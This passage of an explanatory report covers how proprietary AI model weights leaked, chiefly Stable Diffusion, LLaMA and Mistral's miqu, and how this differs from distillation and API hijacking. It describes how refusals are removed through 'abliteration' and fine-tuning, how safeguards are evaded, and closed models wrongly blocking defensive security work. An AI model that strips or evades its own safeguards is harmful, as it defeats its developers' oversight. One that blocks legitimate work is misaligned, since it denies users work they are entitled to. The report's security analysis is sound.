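# Leaks of Proprietary AI Model Weights: How They Happened and What They Show

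## What model weights are and what counts as a leak

AI model weights leak when the file that holds a trained model reaches people its developer did not authorise to have it, or becomes public before or without the developer's decision to release it. The best-known leaks date from 2022 onwards and include image generators (Stable Diffusion and the models of the subscription service NovelAI) and language models (Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral that circulated as "miqu"). An intruder took NovelAI's files from a code repository, whereas LLaMA leaked after Meta had begun to send it to approved researchers. Once the files were online, strangers could run the models on their own machines, and the developers could not switch those copies off.

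### The file and what it takes to run it

An AI model turns an input, such as a written question, into an output by arithmetic. It represents the input as a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function and repeats the procedure through many layers. The developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running it on many examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights to make the output less wrong. NTIA's *Glossary*, part of a 2024 report on openly released models by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output. The definition covers the weights of partly trained models and of fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on new data to change their behaviour.

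A checkpoint is a file or set of files that holds a model's weights at one point in its training. Training one model can produce dozens of checkpoints, and someone who copies a late one has most of what the developer paid for. The files are large but otherwise ordinary. Seven billion weights at two bytes each come to about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are much larger. The policy research organisation RAND (2024) put them in the range of terabytes and argued that their size makes copying easier to notice or prevent.

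Running a checkpoint takes computing hardware and the model's architecture (the number of layers, how they connect and what arithmetic each performs), along with code that implements the architecture. RAND names the hardware and the architecture as the only two things a thief would still need, and neither is much of an obstacle. Many employees must know the architecture, and it is little enough information that an engineer could memorize it. An outsider might also infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND estimated the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It compared this with the reported cost of training, which was $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those are 2024 figures for 2023 models, but the gap between them explains why the weights are worth stealing. A thief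 gets the end product of the computing power, data and research without paying for any of them.

### What the developer loses with the file

As long as a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it handles every request to the model. It can screen questions and answers with separate filters, keep logs, close accounts or retire the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a recent example. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It was able to ban and report the accounts because it runs the system they were using.

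The checkpoint contains none of that machinery. Someone who runs a private copy sends no requests to the developer, so the developer has no log to read and no account to close. NTIA writes in *Background*, a chapter of the same 2024 report, that developers who publish weights can neither rescind access nor moderate use. A site such as Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, can delete its copy, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can still share it by other means, including torrents, which need no central host. NTIA was describing deliberate publication, but the same limits apply when weights get out against the developer's wishes.

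One safeguard, the model's trained refusal of certain requests, is stored in the weights and travels with the file. But anyone who can edit the weights can remove it, for example by fine-tuning or by "abliteration", an alteration that makes a model stop refusing. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for that term. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. He sells protection against such alterations, but the search results suggest that the practice is common.

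NTIA points out that users can get round a model's safeguards even when they can reach it only through a server, either with cleverly worded prompts or by fine-tuning it through a service the developer offers. Conversely, someone who has a very large checkpoint may not be able to use it. NTIA expects large or heavily used models to run mostly in commercial data centres, which matters for legal remedies. A hobbyist can run a 14-gigabyte file without anyone's help, but someone with a terabyte of weights will probably have to rent machines from a company to which the developer can send a legal demand.

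### From closed model to open weights

Whether a copy of a model's weights counts as leaked depends on what the developer allowed, which varies widely. Closed models are the most restrictive case. The developer keeps the weights and lets customers use the model only on its own or a partner's servers, through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are mostly closed.

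Some customers want a copy of the weights. NTIA mentions healthcare and finance, where firms may prefer not to send confidential data to an outside developer. The developer can instead install the model on the customer's hardware or ship it inside a product. It may also give weights to an early-access customer, a company that receives a model or its weights before general release. In all of these arrangements, the developer relies on a contract instead of technical control, and keeping the weights secret depends on the customer's computers and staff.

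In a gated release, the developer gives the weights to applicants it approves, typically academic researchers, under licence terms that forbid passing them on. NTIA places this on a spectrum that also includes staged release, in which a developer releases components gradually so that problems can surface before the next step. It also notes that such licence restrictions can be hard to enforce. The approval process controls who receives the weights from the developer, but it does not technically prevent those recipients from sharing copies.

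An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. The term is narrower than "open source" because the code and training data may stay private. Open-weight models can be used in ways that closed ones can't. For example, when agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly blocked its reverse engineering as an attack, according to CBS News.

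A model can also combine these categories. A company may fine-tune an open-weight model and keep the result closed, so a leak exposes the company's changes to a base that was already public. NovelAI did this with its image models, which it built on Stable Diffusion.

### What counts as a leak, and what does not

The two halves of the definition at the start cover different events. A spy who copies a checkpoint and never shows it to anyone has caused a leak, because the weights have reached someone the developer did not authorise. An approved researcher who posts the file on a forum has also caused a leak, even though no one hacked anything. Both events involve a transfer of the weights themselves.

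News reports use "leak", "theft" and "stealing" much more loosely than this. That makes it harder to judge how secure AI companies are, because each of the events below gets past a different protection, and a failure of one protection is weak evidence about the others.

Leaked documents and source code do not by themselves let outsiders run a model. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a default setting in Anthropic's content management system left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public, including draft announcements of an unreleased model. Outsiders learned the model's name and what Anthropic thought of its abilities, but they could not run it. The failure was in the configuration of a publishing tool, which need not be connected to the systems that store weights. Stolen source code is closer to a weight leak because it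 may reveal a model's architecture, one of RAND's two missing pieces, but it does not supply the expensive one.

Then there is unauthorised use of a model through its normal interface. Attackers who do this use stolen API keys (the passwords by which programs identify themselves) or look for model servers that someone has left open to the internet. Security researchers call it "LLMjacking". The security firm Symantec set up a decoy server in 2026 and logged more than 127,000 outside requests, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Most were scouting for model servers, trying stolen keys or probing for configuration files. One group of attackers sent the decoy a full set of instructions for breaking into other systems, in the belief that a real model would carry them out at its owner's expense. The harm is real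 and can be serious, but it ends when the owner cancels the key or closes the server. The protection at fault is authentication, and the intruder leaves with the model's answers and no copy of the model. (An intruder who gets deeper into such a server might copy the checkpoint too, though a privately run server usually holds an open-weight model that anyone could have downloaded.)

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, causes the most confusion. A company sends a strong model many prompts, stores the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when competitors distill them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges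 with Claude. It attributed some 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The attributions are Anthropic's own and rest on evidence such as internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other companies saw on their platforms. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is valuable training material. Others asked it to grade answers so that its scores could guide another model's training.

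Distillation produces a different set of weights that imitates some of the original model's behaviour. It doesn't require taking any files, though a reader who first learned of it from Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) might think someone had. Because even the best security around the original checkpoint would not prevent distillation, a joint advisory from three US security agencies recommends stricter identity checks and closer monitoring of accounts with enterprise-scale traffic. It also suggests that providers vary their answers or quietly send suspected distillers to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). RAND includes "mimicry" of weights in the scope of its study alongside theft and copying, which is reasonable for a company estimating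 its potential losses but less helpful for identifying which security measure failed.

An early copy of a model already due for publication is a borderline case. In July 2024, a copy of Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest language model, appeared online shortly before Meta released it for anyone to download. This fits the definition of a leak, since the weights reached the public before the date Meta had chosen. But RAND observes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public, so such a leak only ends the developer's secrecy slightly early and perhaps spoils an announcement. Treating it as equal to the leak of a model never meant for release would exaggerate the record of leaks.

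The last case is the reverse, a published model that its developer later withdraws. A Microsoft team released the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and took it down soon afterwards, saying it had missed a required test for toxic output. People who downloaded it in the meantime had the developer's permission, and no outsider had defeated any protection. Copies remained in circulation, which illustrates NTIA's remark that it is difficult to "un-release" weights. This is equally true of leaked weights.

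### The main cases

Seven incidents come up often in discussions of leaked weights, but only four are leaks in the full sense under the distinctions above. Of the other three, Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss were early copies, and WizardLM-2 was a withdrawal. RAND was stricter still in 2024. It knew of one clear case and one arguable case of a leading model escaping permanently, and it cited press reports on LLaMA and the Mistral model.

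- August 2022: Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose research copies circulated online before the public release.
- October 2022: NovelAI's image models, which an intruder took from a code repository.
- March 2023: LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta had meant for approved researchers.
- January 2024: "miqu", a Mistral language model that got out through an early-access customer.
- April 2024: WizardLM-2, which Microsoft published and then withdrew.
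- July 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, which appeared shortly before Meta's own release.
- August 2025: gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight language models, whose files appeared briefly on Hugging Face ahead of their launch.

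## Research copies and disputed releases: Stable Diffusion, 2022–2023

Stable Diffusion leaked in August 2022, a few days before its makers published it. In October 2022, one of the partners behind the model published version 1.5, and another partner called that release a leak. In mid-2023, research copies of a larger successor, SDXL 0.9, spread some weeks before the finished version came out. In all three cases, the weights seem to have come from people who were entitled to have them, and there is no sign of a break-in.

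### The August 2022 leak

Stable Diffusion makes a picture from a written description by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, guided by the text. It works on a compressed version of the image instead of the pixels, a method called latent diffusion that greatly reduces computation. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, published in August 2022, said the model needed under 10 gigabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card and took a few seconds per picture. Someone with a decent gaming computer could therefore use a leaked copy the day they got it.

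The announcement began a two-stage release. Hugging Face would first host the weights for researchers who obtained access, and a public release would follow soon. On 10 August, Kirn's *Stable Diffusion, generative AI tool, now available in public release* (2022) reported that the code was out and academic researchers could get access. A week later, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers had access. Stability AI also had more than 10,000 beta testers making 1.7 million images a day, but most of them typed prompts on the chat platform Discord and got images back, so they did not need the weights.

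Sharing a file with a thousand people is risky even if each of them is unlikely to pass it on. If each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would pass it on would be about 63 percent.

Copies appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the episode to 17 August, about a week after researchers gained access and five days before the public release. According to the entry, 4chan users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the model. The evidence for this is thin because the entry relies on a single TechCrunch article, which probably appeared after the public release, since it opens by describing the model's swift uptake "in its first week". Some of the pictures blamed on the leak may therefore have come from the official version. The entry doesn't identify who posted the file. The most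 likely source is one of the thousand researchers, but that is a guess based on how many of them had access.

The public release came on 22 August. Anyone could then download the model and run it at home, as Willison (2022) wrote the following week in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* recommended version 1.4 and described it as having a few more training steps than version 1.3, which researchers had received. The company labelled the two checkpoints 470k and 440k respectively. If those labels refer to training steps, the public model had about 7 percent more training. The research checkpoint was therefore slightly different from the public one, which is the main difference between this leak and the early copy of Llama 3.1 405B. The 4chan users had a marginally worse model a few days before everyone else.

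### Who could authorise a release

Stable Diffusion had several developers, so it was unclear whose permission counted. The AI Incident Database lists five organisations as its alleged makers, three of which matter for control of the weights. CompVis, a research group at LMU Munich, had developed latent diffusion with Runway, a New York company that sells AI tools for video and design. Stability AI's announcement credited Robin Rombach of CompVis and Patrick Esser of Runway with leading the project. Stability AI, a start-up founded by Emad Mostaque, supplied the computing power. The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* described this as servers with 4,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

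The right to approve or block publication lay with Munich and Runway if it belongs to the people who designed and trained the model, and largely with Stability AI if it belongs to whoever paid for the training. A contract could have settled the matter in either side's favor, but the partners did not publish one.

Stability AI described its role in Stable Diffusion differently at different times. In August 2022 it announced the public release in its own name and, in the same post, pointed readers to DreamStudio, its online image service. Ben Brooks, its head of public policy, told the US Senate in July 2023 that the company had taken over "exclusive development" of the model in 2022 (Brooks, 2023). In its submission to NTIA, *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the company dated this to late 2022. In a footnote, it credited CompVis with releasing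 version 1.0 and Runway with releasing version 1.5, and added that those two maintained the download pages.

By then it mattered legally who had released what. The picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI in January 2023. Bird & Bird, Stability AI's solicitors, report in *Stability AI defeats Getty Images copyright claims in first of its kind* that one of the two claims remaining at the end of the trial was that Stability AI had infringed Getty's copyright by offering the weights of certain versions for download on Hugging Face. The High Court judge Joanna Smith handed down her *Approved Judgment* in November 2025. According to PPC Land's *High Court rules Stable Diffusion training does not infringe copyright*, she held Stability AI responsible only for models it had released through its own platforms, and not for the CompVis release on GitHub, which came before the company's "commercial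 involvement". I would not rely on that last phrase, since it is hard to reconcile with a launch post that advertised DreamStudio.

 

None of this affects the 4chan copies, because no partner had agreed to those. It matters a great deal for version 1.5.

### Version 1.5

Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022. A Hugging Face employee created the model card, the page describing the model, on 20 October, according to the page history in Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* (2022). Stability AI objected almost at once, and a Hugging Face staff member with the username julien-c opened a public thread on the model's page. In the thread, *Legal issue(s)*, julien-c wrote that Stability AI had asked for a takedown and had characterised the model as "a leak of their IP". Hugging Face had not yet received a formal legal request and did not know what agreements, "if any", existed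 between Runway and Stability AI. It flagged the model as disputed, left it up and asked both companies to explain themselves in the thread.

Runway's chief executive, who signed himself Cris, described version 1.5 as a continuation of the published latent diffusion research, named Esser and Rombach as the developers of Stable Diffusion, and pointed to the model's open licence. He denied any breach of intellectual property and thanked Stability AI for "the compute donation to retrain the original model". His case depends largely on the word "donation", because someone who donates computing time does not normally acquire a veto over the result. Stability AI gave no competing account in the thread. Its legal team withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the matter.

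One user in the thread argued that Runway had a legal right to distribute version 1.5. The licence on the earlier versions gave everyone an irrevocable right to distribute the model and its "derivatives", a term that covers any model made by further training, and version 1.5 was made by training version 1.2 further. The argument is reasonable, though a separate agreement between the partners could still have restricted Runway. The user also claimed that nobody could steal any model built on Stable Diffusion, including the ones an intruder had just taken from NovelAI. That doesn't follow, because a licence that lets a company share its modified model does not require the company to share it or permit anyone else to enter its systems and take a copy.

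Other users sided with Stability AI. Some suspected that Runway had broken a promise not to publish, and one complained that it had taken advantage of a name the public associated with Stability AI. Several thought that Stability AI had been holding version 1.5 back until it could make sexual images and celebrity deepfakes harder to produce. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, reported in late November that version 2.0 had introduced such limits. This gives their explanation some support, but it remains an inference about the company's motive.

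On balance, version 1.5 was a release rather than a leak. Runway had the right to hold the weights and claimed the right to publish them. Stability AI soon dropped its objection and later told NTIA, without complaint, that Runway had released the model. If Stability AI did have an agreement that forbade publication, the case would look more like a leak, but better security would still not have helped, because Runway's researcher needed the files to do his work.

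Runway also lost control of the model. It later removed its page, but an archival copy on Hugging Face took its place. IEEE Spectrum has described version 1.5 as particularly implicated in producing child sexual abuse images.

### SDXL 0.9

Stability AI also released its next major model, SDXL, in two stages. It first offered version 0.9 for research only, for a limited period, to collect feedback before a general release of version 1.0 in mid-July 2023. Applicants logged in to Hugging Face with an academic email address and requested two sets of weights, a base model and a "refiner" that adds detail to its pictures. The *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* expressly covered model weights and ruled out commercial use.

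The SDXL 0.9 weights leaked in early July. Aituts' *Stable Diffusion XL LEAK + Midjourney V6 coming NEXT month* reported that they had leaked the day before and were spreading fast, with the official release then scheduled for 18 July. People could already try the model online, but with few settings to adjust. Joe Penna, a member of Stability AI's team, began a comment in a Reddit thread about the leak with "Am I proud of y'all", so he doesn't seem to have considered it a disaster.

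Aituts is a small newsletter and would be weak evidence alone, but Hugging Face's moderation provides better evidence. In a notice titled *Legal issue(s)*, the staff member multimodalart asked one user, at Stability AI's request, to remove SDXL files and called them "the leaked model". Hugging Face would keep the user's whole repository private until the files were gone. The user deleted the folder, and the thread closed. Nine months earlier, the same staff account had created the model card for version 1.5, a model that Hugging Face left up while two companies argued over it. There was no such dispute over the SDXL files, because the uploader did not claim to own the model.

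Stability AI published version 1.0 on 26 July, about three weeks after the leak.

### What the leaks cost

Stability AI lost five days of exclusivity in 2022 and about three weeks in 2023. It lost little secrecy, because the research behind the model was public and the weights soon would be. Anything a competitor could learn from the 4chan copy, it could also learn from the official download the following Monday.

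The leak also reduced control over safety filters less than it might seem. The public release came with a classifier, a separate program that checks each finished picture and removes unwanted ones. Stability AI said that users could readily adjust it, and a commenter in the version 1.5 thread recalled that people had found out how to switch it off "in no time". ETCentric had noted before the release that the model lacked the filters OpenAI's DALL-E 2 used to block pictures of public figures. People could therefore make celebrity deepfakes with the official version. The leak let them start earlier and without having to disable the classifier.

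Licence terms mattered more for SDXL than for the first model. The 2022 public licence allowed commercial use as long as every copy included its rules on ethical and legal use. Copies shared on 4chan may well have lacked those rules, but within days anyone could get a slightly better model with a valid licence. The SDXL 0.9 licence banned commercial use. A business that built on the leaked weights would have taken a legal risk to gain only three weeks, while hobbyists had less reason to care about the ban.

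These cases are also limited as evidence about security because publication was planned. Stability AI gave the 2022 weights to a thousand people when it expected to give them to everyone within weeks, so it had little reason to pay for tighter controls. A company that meant to keep its weights private permanently would presumably choose fewer recipients and watch them more closely. Any company would still find it difficult to hold many recipients to a promise once each has a complete copy.

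The effect of losing a few weeks before release depends on what the developer would have done with them. In August 2022, Stability AI had only a little more training and an optional filter to add. With version 1.5, if the users' suspicions were right, the company wanted time to change what the model itself could draw. In that case, early publication would have kept it from building in a safeguard that users could not simply switch off, and releasing a later version could not add that safeguard to the copies already on people's computers.

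## Copies sent to approved researchers: LLaMA, 2023

LLaMA leaked in early March 2023, about a week after Meta began offering it to researchers. As with Stable Diffusion, the files seem to have come from someone who was allowed to have them. But Stability AI was about to release its weights to everyone, while Meta had announced no such plan, so Meta lost control that it had meant to keep.

LLaMA is a family of four language models that generate text one token at a time. The smallest has 7 billion weights and the largest 65 billion. Meta kept them small on purpose, arguing in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that smaller models would let researchers without much computing equipment take part in the field. By Meta's own figures, reported in The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, the 13-billion-weight version beat OpenAI's 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on many tests. It could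 run on a single data-centre chip that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour. Getting good answers still took some skill, because Meta had not trained LLaMA to hold a conversation. But a model that suited a university laboratory on a small budget also suited hobbyists, start-ups and spammers.

### From application form to download

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced that it would grant access to LLaMA case by case. People in academia, government, civil society and industry research laboratories around the world could apply, including those at rival companies.

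Applicants filled in a Google form linked from the research paper. Meta's *LLaMA*, the instructions that accompanied the code on the software-sharing site GitHub, describes the remaining steps. Once Meta had approved a request, it emailed the applicant a "signed URL". The applicant pasted this into a short script and ran it to download the checkpoints. The code for running the model was on the same public page, so outsiders already had the architecture and lacked only the weights.

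A signed URL is a web address with a code attached. The server checks that the code is genuine, then sends the file to whoever used the link. Meta had vetted the person it emailed, but anyone else who got the link could use it.

The last control was the licence. Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* gave each recipient a personal, non-transferable and revocable right to use LLaMA for non-commercial research. Banned uses included military use, surveillance and biometric processing, and the licence ended automatically if the recipient broke any of its terms.

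The licence allowed recipients to "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" for their own non-commercial research, provided that they attached the licence and a copyright line to any copy they passed on. A researcher who gave the weights to a colleague could argue that this was within the terms. Someone who posted them on an anonymous message board would have a much weaker argument, since the licence was personal and the strangers there had not agreed to it. The licence set no rules on how to store the files or who else in a laboratory could open them. It covered programs, algorithms, code and "software" but, unlike the SDXL 0.9 licence a few months later, did not mention weights by name.

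Meta used these steps to check who was asking, but it is hard to tell how carefully. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak shows secure AI deployment is more of a pipe dream* cited numerous Reddit comments to the effect that Meta gave access "without much questioning". Anonymous comments are weak evidence, and applicants whom Meta turned down may not have posted. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a more specific example. A software engineer who used 4chan turned the 13-billion-parameter model into a chatbot, which other people then prompted to produce hate speech. He said he had downloaded his copy legitimately. The article does not connect him with the leak, but if he was right, Meta's approval had not prevented a use that Meta would presumably have disliked.

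The approval process included no check on what recipients did with the files afterwards. Even a professor with a genuine research project could upload the full set immediately after receiving it.

### The first days of March

Someone posted a torrent of the models on 4chan on Friday 3 March, according to The Verge and Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post to about 9:45 on Thursday evening in India. It was Thursday morning in the United States then, so time zones don't explain the difference. On either date, Meta had kept control of the weights for no more than a week.

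According to the magazine, a user named "llamanon" offered the smallest and largest of the four models in a long-running thread where people tried out chatbots for role-play. At two bytes per weight, the largest model is about 130 gigabytes, which is slow to download but fits easily on a cheap external drive.

Someone then posted the torrent on Meta's own GitHub page by opening a "pull request", a proposed change that anyone can submit to a public repository and the owner can accept or refuse. The request proposed adding the torrent to Meta's download instructions, supposedly to save the company bandwidth, and included a link to the Google form. Analytics India Magazine took this as a dig at the application process. A second pull request offered another set of weights. The requests were public whether or not Meta accepted them, so people who visited the official page to learn how to apply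 could find a way to get the weights without applying.

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who helped distribute the files, gave the most informative account of where they came from. He gave The Verge a written interview on 6 March and published the transcript under his username, shawwn. By his account, he started downloading the torrent, got tired of waiting and looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained a working download link, which he took to be the link Meta had sent to the leaker. He used it to download LLaMA from Meta's servers and told everyone else about the link. It stopped working within two hours, and Presser set up a copy of his own.

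This account comes from one enthusiastic participant, but it fits Meta's published procedure. Recipients had to paste their link into the download script, so a leaker who shared the whole folder unedited would have shared the link too. Analytics India Magazine also reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the files. It said Meta had put the identifier there specifically to catch leakers, but gave no source for this, and an ordinary signed link would also have identified its recipient if Meta kept records.

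Presser believed that Meta had shut the link off on purpose. The timing makes that likely, although a link that reached a preset limit would have looked the same to him. Meta's later download instructions did set such limits, with links expiring after 24 hours or five downloads. A cap of five would probably have stopped Presser's followers sooner, but it would not have stopped the leak, because the leaker needed only one download.

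### What Meta said and declined to say

Meta responded on 6 March with a statement that Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* printed most fully. Meta said it had shared LLaMA for research, as it had earlier language models. It acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. The Verge attributed the remark about circumvention to Joelle Pineau, managing director of Meta AI. In *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*, Nellis reported for Reuters that the company did not plan to change its strategy.

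The statement neither confirmed nor denied the leak, and Meta refused to tell The Verge whether the files were genuine or where they had come from. Reuters could not independently verify the claims on 4chan. But The Verge spoke to several researchers who had downloaded the files, and one of them, the engineer Matthew Di Ferrante, had compared the leaked version with the official one and found that they matched. Meta also began asking websites to remove copies, which it would have had little reason to do if the files were fake.

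Pineau's wording leaves open whether the leaker got round Meta's approval process. People who downloaded the torrent certainly did, and so did the leaker if he or she had lied on the form. But Presser thought that Meta had approved the leaker and sent the link in the normal way. In that case, the process had worked as Meta designed it, and an approved recipient then gave the files away. Meta would need stricter vetting to stop a liar, but that might not stop an honest applicant who later changed his or her mind or believed that everyone should have the model.

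Meta does not appear to have named the leaker publicly, and there is no public record of a penalty. Presser said he would be "shocked" if Meta had not looked up the link in its records, and he doubted that the leaker was an employee. The licence allowed Meta to end the leaker's rights, claim its losses and sue in California, among other options. Meta had no way to take a torrent down, so Analytics India Magazine was wrong to infer that the company had taken no action because the torrent was still available after several days. A lawsuit would probably have become known, but Meta could have refused the leaker any future models without this becoming public.

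The number of people who had the weights is also unknown. Meta (2023) said in July that it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA, and *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (Axios, 2023) repeated the figure. Those were requests, not approvals, and many may have come in after the leak made the model famous, so the figure doesn't show how many links Meta had sent out by the first days of March. In June, Hawley (2023) and fellow US senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how many researchers the company had approved and by what criteria. According to VentureBeat, Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter. Meta does not seem to have published an answer.

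### A failure of security or a foreseeable result

Meta's security arguably failed. The company said that it had chosen a non-commercial research licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", and that it would judge each request individually. Within a week, anyone could get the weights. Meta also made avoidable mistakes. Its download links worked for anyone who had them, and if Presser is right, one still worked after the leaker published it, so for a while Meta itself was supplying LLaMA to unapproved users.

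Securing the download links would not have prevented the leak. Even if Meta had required a password for every download and cancelled each link after one use, an approved researcher would still have had a complete copy and could have made a torrent from it. The weak links made the situation worse only after the files were already on 4chan.

Other measures might have helped more. Meta could have started with a few dozen laboratories it knew well and added others slowly. It could have told recipients that their copies were traceable, which might have deterred someone who valued a career in the field. The leaker's apparent carelessness with the download link suggests that they either hadn't thought about being traced or didn't mind. Hawley and Blumenthal raised the stronger option of letting researchers use the model through an API or in a restricted environment on Meta's own computers, which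 would have left applicants with no file to leak.

That option would have conflicted with the purpose of the release. Meta had complained that limited access to large models made it hard for researchers to understand how and why the models worked, and so to reduce their bias and falsehoods. An API is enough for some of this research, but researchers usually need the weights to study a model's internal calculations or retrain it freely. The senators accepted part of this argument, writing that access to the full model allowed research and testing that closed systems did not readily permit. Meta could have offered most applicants an API and given the weights only to the few whose projects required them. Fewer copies could then have leaked, but Meta would have had to run a service for everyone else.

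Hawley and Blumenthal, by contrast, argued that Meta should have expected the leak. They wrote that the model had appeared online "regrettably, but predictably", and that Meta must have anticipated abuse given its "seemingly minimal protections". But they were writing three months later, when it was easy to call the leak predictable, and they were still asking Meta what protections it had used. When the news broke, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish called "open sourcing these models" a terrible idea and predicted a wave of personalised spam, though LLaMA's licence was much more restrictive than that phrase implies.

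Stable Diffusion's leak six months earlier is better evidence that the LLaMA leak was foreseeable, because Meta could have known about it in February. Meta was inviting applications from much of the world's research community. If it approved only one in a hundred of its 100,000 requests, it sent out about a thousand copies and ran the same risk as Stability AI. Many people outside research also wanted the model, partly because OpenAI's ChatGPT had made language models famous a few months before.

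Meta said that it had handled LLaMA in the same way as earlier models, and Vice described the incident as the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. If both statements are correct, the method had worked before, and Meta had some reason to expect it to work again. But fewer people wanted the earlier models, which interested mainly specialists, so those releases had not tested whether the method would work when the public was eager to run its own version of ChatGPT.

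Some critics went further and suggested that Meta did not much mind the leak. The senators put "leak" in quotation marks and pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that Facebook was trying to exploit an "open access" niche to distinguish itself from its rivals. Anthropic competes with Meta and keeps its own models closed, but Meta's language gave Clark's claim some support. Meta announced that it was "publicly releasing" LLaMA, and BigDATAwire's *Meta Releases LLaMA Foundation Language Models to Researchers* (2023) quoted Zuckerberg's commitment to an "open model of research".

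Still, Meta probably did not want this leak, since it sent takedown requests and, if Presser understood events correctly, cut off the link in the middle of the night. Meta's decision to offer the next version, Llama 2, as a free download in July came after the leak and may have been partly a response to it, so it is weak evidence of what the company intended in February. The most plausible explanation is that Meta accepted some risk of a leak in order to allow wide research use. This would explain why the controls were so light and why Meta kept the same strategy afterwards.

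"Foreseeable" therefore describes the leak better, because the main cause was the decision to send complete copies to a large and varied group of people. That does not excuse the leaker. Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that failing to respect good-faith attempts to share technology would make it harder for people to release things. A developer that expects one recipient in a thousand to leak its model may decide not to share it with any of them.

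After the leak, Meta's application process still restricted people who respected its terms, but it no longer kept LLaMA from anyone else. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA* gives an example from the same month. Researchers at Stanford University had fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions and named the result Alpaca, but they withheld its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, even though 4chan users were already running LLaMA on their own machines without permission.

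## Copies held by customers: Mistral's "miqu" and models shipped inside products

In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers put one of Mistral's language models online. The model leaked even though Mistral had given the weights only to a few selected businesses, each with a commercial relationship to protect. There were probably far fewer copies than Meta had sent to researchers. Customers also receive weights when a developer ships a model inside a phone app or a web browser, and since 2025 Google and OpenAI have placed closed models on machines outside their own data centres.

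### The miqu leak

On or about 28 January, a Hugging Face user called "miqudev" uploaded an unfamiliar language model named "miqu". According to VentureBeat, an anonymous 4chan user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it that day. The model had 70 billion weights, slightly more than the largest LLaMA. One clue to its origin was a note on the upload page that the model used Mistral's prompt format.

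Miqu came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on EQ-Bench, which tests how well a model understands emotions in written scenes. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that in most early tests miqu did at least as well as Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published. Hobbyists ran these tests within days of the upload, so the scores are rough, but they explain why so many people wanted to know who had made the model.

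Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at the bank JP Morgan, wondered on LinkedIn whether the name stood for "MIstral QUantized". Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes a model smaller and cheaper to run but reduces its quality somewhat. Seventy billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Other users suspected a publicity stunt, since Mistral liked to release models without fanfare and had put out Mixtral as a torrent. Others blamed a rogue employee or customer.

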